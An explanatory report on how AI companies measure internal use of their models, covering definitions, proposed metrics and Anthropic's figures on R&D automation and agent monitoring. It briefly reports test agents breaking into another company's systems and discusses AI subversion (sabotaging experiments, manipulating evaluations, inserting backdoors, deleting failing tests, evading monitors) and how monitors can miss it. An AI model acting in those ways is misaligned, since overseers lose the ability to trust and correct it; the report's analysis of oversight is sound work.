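# Internal and external deployment metrics at AI companies: what developers can measure about the use of their own models, and who gets to see it

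## What separates internal from external deployment?

Companies that train frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, both use those models themselves and sell them. Internal deployment is use of a model within the company that developed it. External deployment is use by customers, partners or the public. A company that offers a chatbot can measure how far the product has spread by counting how many people open it in a week. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a figure for internal use, saying that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's own AI research and development (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes leading as doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

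Measures of internal and external use can't substitute for each other. A chatbot could gain a hundred million weekly users without changing how its developer builds the next model, and a model that no customer has used could be doing much of that development work.

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and studying AI systems, including writing training code, preparing data, running experiments and testing the results. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its output improves, while inference runs the trained model to produce output. Models read and write text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or part of a long one, so the number of tokens roughly measures how much inference a model has done. An agent is a model set up to work through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files as it goes, unlike a plain chatbot that answers one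 question and stops. Programmers and agents usually change a company's shared code through pull requests, which are bundles of proposed changes that someone reviews before merging. Pull requests leave a record, so they are one of the easier traces of internal use to count.

### Two definitions

Internal deployment is usually defined by who can access the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words. Much of the worry behind the definition is about visibility. Once a model is on sale, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that a model kept inside a company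 produces no such signals, so regulators learn what the company chooses to tell them. Such a model may also run with fewer restraints. Staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal system may be allowed to launch training runs, which no public chatbot is.

Defining internal deployment as exclusively internal use creates a measurement problem when a model is released. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public got it, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. Under the exclusive definition, GPT-4 stopped being internally deployed on release day, although OpenAI's engineers presumably kept using it for the same work. A metric built on that definition would show internal use dropping to zero that day. Pistillo fairly describes internal deployment as an umbrella term and allows that the exclusivity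 may be temporary or permanent, but the metric would still miss internal use after release.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses in-house for "privileged tasks", whether or not the public can also use it. These are tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. They list AI R&D, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, alignment and safety research (alignment being the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and maintaining the core infrastructure. They reason that what outsiders would most want to know, such as how much autonomy the models have and what controls surround them, matters just as much when the model is also on sale. They prefer a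 separate term, "unreleased models", for models that only the developer can use, because these pose the added problem that outsiders can't easily judge what a thief could do with them.

This definition has a different gap. It omits anything a company does with its models other than AI development and the infrastructure behind it. Pistillo mentions use by legal and human resources departments, and Kwon and Casper mention analysing users' behaviour to tune the algorithms that keep them engaged. One of the two dangers that most concern Stix and colleagues is a small group inside a company using a very capable model to accumulate power, yet the list of privileged tasks doesn't include advising a chief executive on strategy. Charnock and colleagues partly answer this by saying that a model kept strictly in-house will very likely do privileged work as well, and so fall under their definition anyway.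 But covering a model doesn't cover every use of it, and a usage metric counts uses. A developer could report every privileged task accurately and still omit how its executives use the model.

For measurement, a broad definition of internal deployment works best, one that covers any use of a model within the company that developed it, whatever the task and whether or not the public can also use the model. Developers can then record the type of task and the model's release status for each use, instead of using them to decide which uses count.

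### Who uses it, who can get it, who holds the records

The word "internal" can refer to who is using a model, whether the developer has released it, or who holds the data about its use. The first two are distinct, since an employee can use a released model and an outsider can use an unreleased one. The third causes more confusion, because most of what anyone knows about external use also comes from the developers themselves.

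Conversations with a chatbot pass through the provider's servers, and other people don't see them. Anthropic (2026) describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a running study of how people use Claude. It draws on conversations on the company's website, which capture consumer use, and on traffic through its API, which other firms' software uses to send requests to the model. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company and its head of policy, presented the index as a way to contribute data that society needs. Society can't readily gather this data itself, so some of the reasons to be careful with a developer's figures on its own engineers also apply to its figures on outside users.

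The exceptions are mostly cases where use leaves public traces. Many programmers store code written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on GitHub, a website where anyone can see public commits (saved batches of changes). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put Claude Code's share at 4.5% of all public commits, or 2.6 million a week. That count can mix internal and external use, since a commit that an Anthropic employee makes to a public project with Claude Code would count like any other.

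Outsiders need a developer's permission to see the data it holds about internal deployment. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote in November 2026 that the company had given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

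### Four cases

An Anthropic engineer who writes training code with Claude Code is using a tool that any customer can buy, so the exclusivity definition, read strictly, doesn't cover this use. Yet Kwon and Casper, who hold that definition, use Claude Code as their opening example of internal deployment. The example can still fit, because they describe Claude Code configured to reach a company's proprietary code and infrastructure, and no customer has that configuration. Stix and colleagues also count the prompts and databases around a model as part of the "system". But on that reading almost any in-house setup is exclusive, and the definition amounts to use within the company. Charnock and colleagues' definition covers the engineer's use regardless of configuration, since writing training code is machine learning engineering and therefore privileged. Anthropic publishes analyses of Claude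 Code sessions from its own data, and what those figures mean depends on whether employees' sessions are included.

Definitions also differ on whether an unreleased model still counts as internal when its developer shares it with selected partners. Pistillo has collected several definitions. Meta's covers models "exclusively available to Meta personnel", whereas Acharya and Delaney, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, allow for a few outside experts. Stix and colleagues write "exclusively", but their footnote on who might have access lists government partners, artists in early-access programmes and evaluators hired to attack the system. Some looseness is hard to avoid. On a strict reading, a model would stop being internal as soon as a safety evaluator got a login, and Charnock and colleagues record that four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) gave METR access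 to their strongest in-house models for a risk report it published in 2026. It is simpler to classify each use than to classify the model. Use by a partner for its own work is external deployment and use by the developer's staff is internal deployment, so an unreleased model can be deployed both ways at the same time.

Agents running in training or evaluation are harder to classify, because nobody is relying on their work. In one common form of training, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training process adjusts it according to how well each attempt went. In an evaluation, the developer sets tasks to find out what the model can do. Kwon and Casper separate internal deployment from development, the stage at which a tool is "not yet operational", and these agents seem to fall under development. Charnock and colleagues list model evaluations among the privileged tasks, but that probably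 means helping to carry out an evaluation rather than being tested in one.

In practice, internal use is difficult to separate from training and testing. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, describes deploying several snapshots of the model "for provisional internal use and evaluation" during late-stage training, so the model was being trained, tested and used over the same period. An agent attempting a practice task is also running inference, so a developer that counts such runs will calculate that a larger share of its inference serves its own purposes.

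In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). No customer was involved, so the use was internal even though it affected another company. This is a good reason to include test agents when measuring internal use.

### Amount, effect and oversight

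A figure on internal or external deployment may measure how much a model is used, what effect that use has, or how closely anyone monitors it. These are easy to confuse.

Amount is the easiest to measure because computers automatically log most of it, including weekly users, tokens, pull requests and agents at work. Soni reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The 26% figure is also a measure of amount. It is a share of the work and doesn't show how much faster the work goes. If the tasks that Claude leads were never the bottleneck, research could be moving at much the same pace as before.

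Measuring AI's effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which logs don't record. The amount of code produced, for example, can rise much more than research progress does. In a July note, METR (2026) considered reasons why a rise in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce might overstate the gain in research. AI code might take more than twice as many lines to do the same job. Much of it might be low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers might also be producing code that contributes nothing, because they enjoy making it with AI.

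The same log of merged code can be consistent with very different gains in output. Suppose a team used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 300, with AI writing the additional 200. Measured in lines, output has tripled. If the AI's code is twice as long as it needs to be, those 200 lines do the work of 100, and real output has doubled. If that code is also worth a tenth as much as the team's earlier code, the gain is 10%.

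Even a real gain in researchers' productivity does not speed up research by the same amount. METR observes in its note that AI R&D depends on compute (computing power) as well as labour. Anthropic's claim that the overall uplift to its R&D was "well short of" a doubling could therefore be true even if its researchers had become more than twice as productive, since they would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

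Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks reveal a good deal about models' capabilities but can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside attempt to estimate that speedup from such evidence.

Oversight metrics measure how much of the agents' activity a person or an automated monitor checks, and what the checks catch. Soni reports that Anthropic screens every action before an agent takes it, and that in August the company blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 actions. The rate is hard to interpret on its own, because it would be low if the agents behaved well or if the screen missed most of what it should stop. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosures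 that would help: what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews and by what method, and whether agents typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days.

Using a model more can also reduce oversight of its work. The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude has written more of Anthropic's code. A company in that position can let the review queue grow, have machines do some of the reviewing, or review less carefully. The last two options would get more pull requests merged than the first, but with less human oversight.

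The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post offers three measurements: how much of AI R&D the AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. None of them directly measures the effect named in the title, the pace of AI development.

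## What can a company measure about its own use of its models?

Running the business already produces most of the records a developer would need to measure its own use of its models. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test whether a new mix of training data improves a small model. The agent's log contains the request, every command the agent ran and the number of tokens it used. If the agent proposes a change to the shared code, the repository stores the change, the reviewer's name and the time of the merge. The experiment runs as a job on the compute cluster, the developer's pool of AI chips, and the scheduling software records how many chips the job occupied and for how long. If the team then wants to use the new data in a large training run, a manager has to sign off, which leaves an approval record. Payroll records list the researcher's team and salary.

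To learn how long a task would have taken a researcher without an agent, a developer has to run a controlled experiment or ask the researcher. Asking takes much less work, so developers also survey their staff.

### What the records can yield

A developer can use its code repositories to count merged code by month, team and reviewer, and to see how often somebody had to repair a change later. It is harder to measure how much of the code AI wrote, because an engineer may rewrite half of an agent's draft before submitting it. Code counts also leave out the rest of a researcher's job. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In METR's July note, Thomas Kwa infers from that rise that a researcher's output more than doubled under every economic model he tries, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.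 The conclusion is Kwa's own, and some of his METR colleagues disagree with it.

Agent logs hold far more detail than anyone can read, so a developer needs software to sort them by type of task. A list of commands may not reveal what the task was for, and other documents can fill that in. Anthropic built its automation index from internal work records that included messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

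The developer also has to decide which sessions count as internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) counts the use of a released model as internal only if the company's own version has enhanced capabilities, expanded access or weaker safety filters. Under that rule, an engineer who switches from such a version to the commercial one is no longer counted, even if their work stays the same.

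Cluster job records show how the company used its chips, and payroll and accounts show what it spent on people. Approval records show who authorised a training run or a release, but they may not show what part AI played, since a manager can sign a memo without mentioning that a model drafted it.

Outsiders see little of what a company can measure about its own use of its models. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is too weak to measure or forecast automated AI R&D, and that nearly all useful data comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones.

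*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes fourteen metrics. Five use tests and experiments to measure what models could do or what monitors could catch. The other nine concern daily use. For each one, the paper describes how a company would collect it, how feasible that is and how sensitive the result would be. The sensitivity ratings run from low for staff surveys to high for compute.

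### Surveys of staff and of decisions

The simplest of the nine is a regular survey in which researchers report how they use AI and how much it helps them. They would answer separately for tasks such as coding, designing experiments, analysing data and reviewing AI output. Chan and colleagues rate its feasibility as high because most organisations already survey their staff. A developer could also compare teams to find out whether AI helps its safety researchers as much as it helps the people who train its models.

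The main weakness is that the answers are subjective and depend heavily on the question. The sample questions include ones about the percentage speed-up on a task and the hours saved each week. A researcher whose coding takes 5 hours a week with AI, instead of 20 without it, could truthfully report a fourfold speed-up on coding or 15 hours saved. If all her work would take 40 hours without AI, it now takes 25, so her overall speed-up is 1.6-fold.

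A report that staff are "four times as productive" could mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives a demanding interpretation. The company would have to value its AI as highly as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, and the gain would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely.

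Speed can also rise much more than the value of the work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported that AI tools gave them a median threefold gain in speed but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR had expected value to rise less than speed. Someone who can make charts three times as fast may make charts that nobody needs. METR also found tentative reasons to doubt that the reported gains were this large.

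Survey answers can drift over time even if the benefit stays the same. Novelty may inflate early estimates, while people who have grown used to the tools may expect more of them and report a smaller gain. Once a task is fully automated, they may also stop counting it as part of their job and leave its benefit out of their answers. A developer that surveys its staff regularly at least doesn't have to rely on their memory of earlier periods. METR's respondents had to think back a year to estimate that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025.

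How a company runs the survey matters too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's objections included the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions. It also cited its earlier experience that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR later treated informal Slack polls at Anthropic as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't speed up the company by the same amount.

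Another survey would cover AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide compute between teams and when to release a model. For each decision, the people involved would mark on a checklist whether AI had generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, flagged a risk that changed the outcome, or made a recommendation they adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial AI's involvement was and describe any human oversight of it. A company could add these questions to the forms managers already fill in to approve a training run.

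Chan and colleagues recommend this survey as one of the most feasible places to start tracking oversight, yet rate its feasibility as only low to moderate. The forms would be easy to add, but the company first has to define which decisions are high-stakes and what counts as involvement. The main weakness is again self-reporting, and here people may have a motive to answer inaccurately. For example, a research lead may not want to admit that a model chose the research agenda. The survey also would not measure whether the decisions were good.

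### Time, defects and subversion

A developer could avoid some of the problems of self-reporting by tracking how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to categorise the activity on a researcher's screen. Some categories would cover ordinary research, including writing code, designing experiments and attending meetings, while others would cover prompting AI agents, reviewing their output and debugging their behaviour. The company would report the mean and median share of time in each category. A shift from ordinary research towards working with agents would be strong evidence of automation, and the hours people spend on review would show how much oversight they do.

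Time data would also make the code counts more informative. If people merge eight times as much code but spend twice as many hours coding and prompting, they are producing four times as much code per hour.

Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as moderate. Someone has to write the software, and employees have to accept having their screens tracked. The main weakness is that time is a poor measure of effort or output. If a researcher starts twenty agents before a meeting, the software might record only a few minutes of prompting, however much work the agents then do. It also can't record time spent thinking about a problem on the way home. Time use can also change because the company's priorities have changed.

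A company can check whether review works by measuring the share of AI-generated work that has defects at each level of review. It would randomly sample pull requests, data analyses and logs from monitoring training runs. For each item, it would record whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and how serious any defects were. It would also record whether someone found each defect during review, after review but before the work went into production, or later.

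The meaning of a defect rate can change with when the defects are found and how much of the code people review. Suppose a company samples 1,000 AI-written pull requests in the spring, when a person reviews every one. Reviewers catch 40 defects, each in a different pull request, and 10 more turn up later. In the summer the company stops human review of half its AI-written code. In a new sample of 1,000, reviewers catch 20 defects and 25 turn up later. The defect rate has fallen from 5% to 4.5%, but the number of defects found later has risen from 10 to 25.

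Newer work will also look cleaner than older work, because people have had less time to find its defects. A fair comparison would count only the defects found within a fixed period after the merge, such as 90 days.

Tracking defects in AI-produced work takes the most effort of the oversight metrics that Chan and colleagues suggest, and they rate its feasibility as low to moderate. The company would have to tag which parts of its output AI produced. People can agree fairly easily on what counts as a defect in code, but researchers can reasonably disagree about a scientific analysis, and an error in one may emerge long after publication. The metric's main weakness is that it includes only the defects someone finds, and checks developed to catch human mistakes may be worse at catching AI's.

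Chan and colleagues have a separate metric for subversion, which covers incidents in which an AI system tries to undermine real R&D work, such as by sabotaging an experiment, manipulating evaluation results or inserting a backdoor (a hidden way into a program) into production code. Failed attempts count too. For each incident, the company would record what the system tried to do, on which task and with how much autonomy, how it was detected, and how much damage it did or could have done. The company would also assess whether the behaviour looked goal-directed or more like a misunderstanding.

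The data would come from automated monitoring of agents' activity. Such monitoring takes a lot of engineering and compute, so Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as low to moderate, although some companies have started to build it. Mint reports that Anthropic screens each agent action before it happens and analyses agents' activity afterwards. Deciding what to count is the hard part. An agent that deletes a failing test may be hiding a problem or may have misread its instructions, and its written reasoning can be a misleading rationalisation. The main weakness is under-detection, because the number of recorded incidents would fall if agents became better at evading the monitors.

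### People, compute and money

If AI takes over research work, a developer might need fewer researchers. A headcount metric would count the company's AI researchers by seniority and team, excluding business staff and people who build products on existing models. Chan and colleagues would also track how much researchers' performance varies, using proxies such as salaries, compute budgets, the number of code changes or the completion of set goals. Growing variation could mean that people who use AI well are increasingly outperforming those who don't.

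Tracking the headcount and performance of research staff is moderately to highly feasible, because human resources departments have most of the data, though performance is difficult to measure consistently. The main weakness is that headcount may grow even as AI automates much of the research. As long as people are still needed for some steps, such as setting the research direction, AI can make each of them more valuable, and the company may hire more. Funding and the labour market also affect hiring.

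Compute is a more direct sign of how much a company relies on its own models. The proposed metric would count a developer's compute in arithmetic operations and divide it between evaluation, experiments, internal inference, external deployment and each stage of training. If internal inference takes a growing share, staff and their agents are probably relying on the models more. Comparing internal inference with external deployment helps to separate automation from the company's general growth.

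Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as moderate to high. Developers probably track compute closely already, because it is expensive and they have to reserve hardware for large training runs months ahead. They would still have to sort that compute by use. One classifier could label the jobs on the cluster, and another could label the logs of internal chats and agents.

The result still depends on how the company classifies its compute, for instance on whether it counts agents' practice runs as training or as internal inference. The other main weakness is that the measure doesn't account for efficiency. If a new model does the same work with half the compute, internal inference falls by half even though AI is doing as much as before.

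Capital share applies a similar idea to money. Chan and colleagues define it as compute costs for R&D as a percentage of all R&D spending:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending, including labour, compute and other costs}} \times 100$$

As AI does more of the work that people used to do, compute should make up a larger share of the company's spending relative to salaries. This share is easy to calculate from accounts the company already keeps for budgeting and tax, and Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as high. Standard tax definitions of R&D could also make companies easier to compare.

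The main weakness of the capital share is that it can change for reasons unrelated to automation. A developer that spends $6 billion of its $8 billion R&D budget on compute has a capital share of 75%. If compute prices fall by a third while the same people and AI do the same work, the developer spends $4 billion out of $6 billion on compute, and the share falls to 67%.

A price fall can also hide real automation. If AI lets the company cut its 2 billion dollars of other spending by a third as well while prices fall, compute remains 75% of the total and the metric doesn't change. If the company instead adds 3 billion dollars of training runs, with no change in prices or staff, compute's share rises from 75% to 82%.

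The compute breakdown helps account for training runs because it shows whether the extra spending went to training or inference. A company could also divide its spending on internal inference for R&D by its researchers' pay. This narrower ratio would exclude training runs, but it would still change with compute prices.

### Permissions

A developer can also record how much human approval its agents need by default for actions such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive data, along with any notable exceptions. If agents may launch large training runs without approval, AI has probably taken over more of the research, and mistakes matter more.

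A company that uses agents for R&D has to make these decisions anyway, so it mostly has to collect them from different teams and keep them up to date. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as moderate to high. The main weakness is that practice may differ from policy. Managers may grant exceptions freely, and a person who must approve every change may approve all of them without reviewing them. Defects by level of review would be a useful check, since they could show whether formal approval catches anything.

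The risk of a permission also depends on monitoring. An agent that is free to merge code is riskier if nobody monitors it than if its every action is screened. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask developers to report permissions together with their monitoring, security test results and how staff use the models.

### Reading the metrics together

Almost any change in one of these metrics could have an innocent explanation, so Chan and colleagues want companies to read them in combination. Their example is a simultaneous rise in the use of AI for high-stakes decisions and in defects in AI-generated work. The greater use might be harmless if the AI is reliable, and the extra defects might be tolerable if they are in minor code that is easy to repair. If both rise, though, faulty work may be influencing decisions about what to train or release, and the company has reason to check.

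Even then the explanation could be benign, since a company that improves its checks will find more defects. If people find more defects during review and fewer afterwards, the checks have probably improved.

Combining metrics works best when they go wrong for different reasons. Capital share and the compute breakdown complement each other because only capital share depends on prices. Combining defect counts with subversion counts helps less, because both depend on somebody noticing a problem. An AI system that hid its mistakes well would lower both counts.

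Combining figures from several companies is riskier. If one developer counts a quick glance as human review and another requires a detailed audit, their defect rates would not be comparable.

Most of the nine metrics are lagging indicators, which show automation only after it has happened. Researchers can report only on work they have already done, and a company can count a defect only after someone finds it. Accounts and headcount can be slower still. If a company gives its staff a much stronger model in January, their habits may change by March, but the accounts for those months might not be ready until May, and the company might not alter its hiring until the next annual budget. Chan and colleagues warn that by the time the figures look worrying, there may be much less chance to intervene. Permission lists can give earlier notice where a company decides what agents may do before they start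 doing it. Capability tests can too, but it is hard to predict from a test score how much real work AI will take over.

Delaney and colleagues, by contrast, describe detailed reporting on AI R&D automation as a leading indicator of accelerating AI capabilities. The two descriptions are compatible, because a figure that trails automation by a few months could still come out before the more capable models that automation helps to build.

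How much warning a measure of automation gives of faster AI progress depends on what limits research. Suppose AI does nine of the ten tasks in a research project, but everything has to wait for a person to do the tenth, choosing what to try next. The measure would be 90%, even though progress had hardly sped up. If AI then took over the tenth task, the measure would rise by only ten points, but progress could speed up dramatically.

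## What have companies published about internal use, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Anthropic calls its September 2026 figures on automation, oversight and compute a snapshot, and expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the company plans to keep publishing them to narrow the gap between what developers know about their own work and what the public knows.

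Outsiders can't recompute Anthropic's figures, but they can examine how the company produced each one, work out what else would have to be true for it to be correct, and compare it with the company's other published figures.

### The R&D Automation Index

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Forecasters often extrapolate what is easy to measure, such as compute or benchmark scores, and miss much of what researchers do. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) therefore proposes a detailed list of researchers' tasks. O*NET is a database of about 1,000 jobs in the US economy, but its task descriptions are too broad for this purpose. Epoch AI's list has six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Epoch AI staff rated each task by how much they thought current AI automates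 it.

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work much as before |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
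| AL4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

A task can still count as AL4 if a person steps in several times, since correcting course is part of that level's definition. The top level, AL5, is less clear because descriptions of it differ. Epoch AI's wording allows a little human involvement, whereas Mint describes Anthropic's AL5 as work in which AI identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys a solution, all without a person. If someone glances at the result before it goes live, the task might be AL5 under Epoch AI's wording but AL4 under Mint's. Anthropic's finding that none of its work had reached AL5 is therefore a little less reassuring than it would be under Epoch AI's wording.

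Anthropic applied the scale to a much longer list of its own. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, the company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Of these, 378 were at the finest level, so each would hold about 40 tasks on average. Claude then researched how the company carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

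By this measure, 26% of the work in August 2026 was at AL4, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where people still make the decisions, and less than 10% was at the three lowest levels.

Press reports blurred these categories. Ghaffary wrote that Claude "collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work, but that figure includes the 26% that Claude leads. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes the 90% as the share in which Claude takes part in some way. That description would also cover AL1 and AL2, so the share with any AI involvement could be higher than 90%.

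The choice of records can bias the index before anyone rates a task. Work that leaves a written trace is easier to sample than a conversation in a corridor or an hour spent thinking about a strange result, and agents leave long logs of what they do. If the sample contains too much agent work and too little thinking, the index will be too high. Interviews with researchers, or the time tracking that Chan and colleagues propose, could show how much work the records miss.

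Calculating a share of "work" also requires weighting each task, and the choice of weights can matter more than the ratings. Suppose that each month a team fixes 60 failing tests at half an hour each, designs 10 experiments at eight hours each, and makes 2 decisions about research direction at twenty hours each. AI leads the test fixing, and people lead the other two. AI then leads one of the three kinds of task (33%), 60 of the 72 individual tasks (83%), and 30 of the 150 hours (20%).

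Tasks can be weighted by time in more than one way. When AI takes over a task, people spend fewer hours on it, so weighting by people's current hours would reduce the weight of the most automated work. Weighting by how long each task would take without AI avoids this, but it requires estimating those times. The best choice depends on the purpose. A forecast of how much faster research could go, for example, should give more weight to tasks that other work has to wait for.

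Using Claude as the judge creates another possible bias. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the challenges the company describes, along with the lack of standard methods. A single AI judge doesn't get tired and can apply the same wording to thousands of tasks, but it may share the blind spots of the Claude model that researches each task. If that model describes an agent's work too generously, the judge may have no way to detect this.

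The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters most, because so much of the work is at AL3. Suppose the judge rates one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and makes no other mistakes. If it reports 26% at AL4 and 65% at AL3, the correct figures are about 19% and 72%, so the error has raised the headline AL4 figure by more than a third.

In a related study for *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic checked whether an AI judge simply favoured AI. It found 129 moments in real Claude Code sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, to the researcher's own next step 64% of the time. The figure for its best model the previous November was 51%. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's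 next step had been good. The judge then preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

That check makes it unlikely that the judge always sides with Claude, though it doesn't show how often the judge agrees with people. A natural check for the automation index would be to have several researchers rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the judge's answers. This would also show how often the researchers disagree with one another. If they can't agree on whether AI "leads" a task, a precise percentage at that level means little. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own ratings are quite subjective.

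The rise since February is harder to interpret than the August level. Campbell reports that Anthropic's chart of the index starts in August 2025, eleven months before the records that supplied the tasks. If the company rated the earlier months using the July list, it left out any tasks that people had stopped doing by July, and it may have included tasks that hardly existed in 2025, such as supervising large groups of agents.

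A threshold can also make gradual change look sudden. If people rewrote half of Claude's work on a task in February, a third in April and a tenth in August, the judge might rate the task AL3 on the first two dates and AL4 on the third, even though Claude had improved throughout. If many tasks were just below the threshold in spring, steady improvement would move them all over it within a few months. The rise from under 1% to 26% is strong evidence that Claude's role grew, since only a very large error could otherwise produce it, but it doesn't show that Claude was doing 26 times as much.

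The same pace might not continue, either. The tasks that remain at AL3 may be there because they need judgement that Claude lacks, or because nobody has handed them over yet. The index can't distinguish these cases. The list of tasks will also change. Epoch AI gives the example of memos, which people write to tell each other what they have learned. AI systems might have other ways to share it, in which case nobody would need to automate the memo.

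### Oversight figures

According to Infobae, Anthropic describes its monitoring with three variables. Coverage is how much of the agents' activity is monitored, latency is how quickly the monitors respond, and the escalation rate is how much activity they pass on for further review.

Monitoring coverage was 100% for the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The online monitor, which screens actions before agents take them, usually responds within seconds. Speed matters because an alarm that arrives an hour after an agent deletes a dataset is too late to prevent the deletion. The coverage figure excludes Anthropic's less-used platforms, which may or may not be fully monitored. Even a small unmonitored platform could matter if its agents had broad permissions.

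If the billion decisions Anthropic analysed from August all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour. No group of people could approve decisions at that rate across all the agents, so the first check has to be automatic.

Anthropic's block rate of one decision in 47,000 doesn't show how many dangerous actions its monitor missed. If a company's agents attempted a billion actions, 25,000 of them dangerous, a monitor that stopped 85% of the dangerous ones would block roughly 21,000, or one in 47,000, and miss fewer than 4,000. If a million of the actions were dangerous, a monitor that stopped only about 2% of them would have the same block rate but miss almost 980,000.

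Blocked actions also include false alarms. If most of the 21,000 were harmless commands that looked suspicious, the block rate overstates how often Claude misbehaves, and the monitor mostly wastes engineers' time. IT之家 says the monitor can adjust actions as well as block them, so a count of blocks may leave out milder interventions.

A company can estimate what its monitor misses by running it on a test set of actions known to be dangerous. It can also have people examine a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed, but sampling alone isn't enough when dangerous actions are rare. If people examined 10,000 allowed actions and found none that were dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That would be 300,000 in a billion, or fourteen times as many as the monitor blocked.

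A second monitor analyses agents' activity after the fact. According to Mint, it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to human reviewers. Anthropic designed the monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents and can't be recognised from any single action.

The escalation rate is one to two per thousand, but reports differ on the unit. Business Today describes it as a share of transcripts, so 100,000 flagged transcripts a week would imply 50 to 100 million transcripts in total. A billion decisions in August is about 226 million a week, so each transcript would contain only two to five decisions, which is very few for an agent that works through a task in many steps. IT之家 describes the rate as a share of agent activity. If that means decisions, the monitor would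 flag 226,000 to 452,000 decisions a week, or two to five in each flagged transcript, which seems more plausible. The billion decisions could also have been only part of the total.

Either way, people see very little of the activity. Fifty cases out of 100,000 flagged transcripts is one in 2,000. The fifty could reflect how many cases were serious, or how many the reviewers had time to read. A company could find out which by having people read a random sample of the cases that didn't reach them. If some were as worrying as the fifty that did, the company would need more reviewers.

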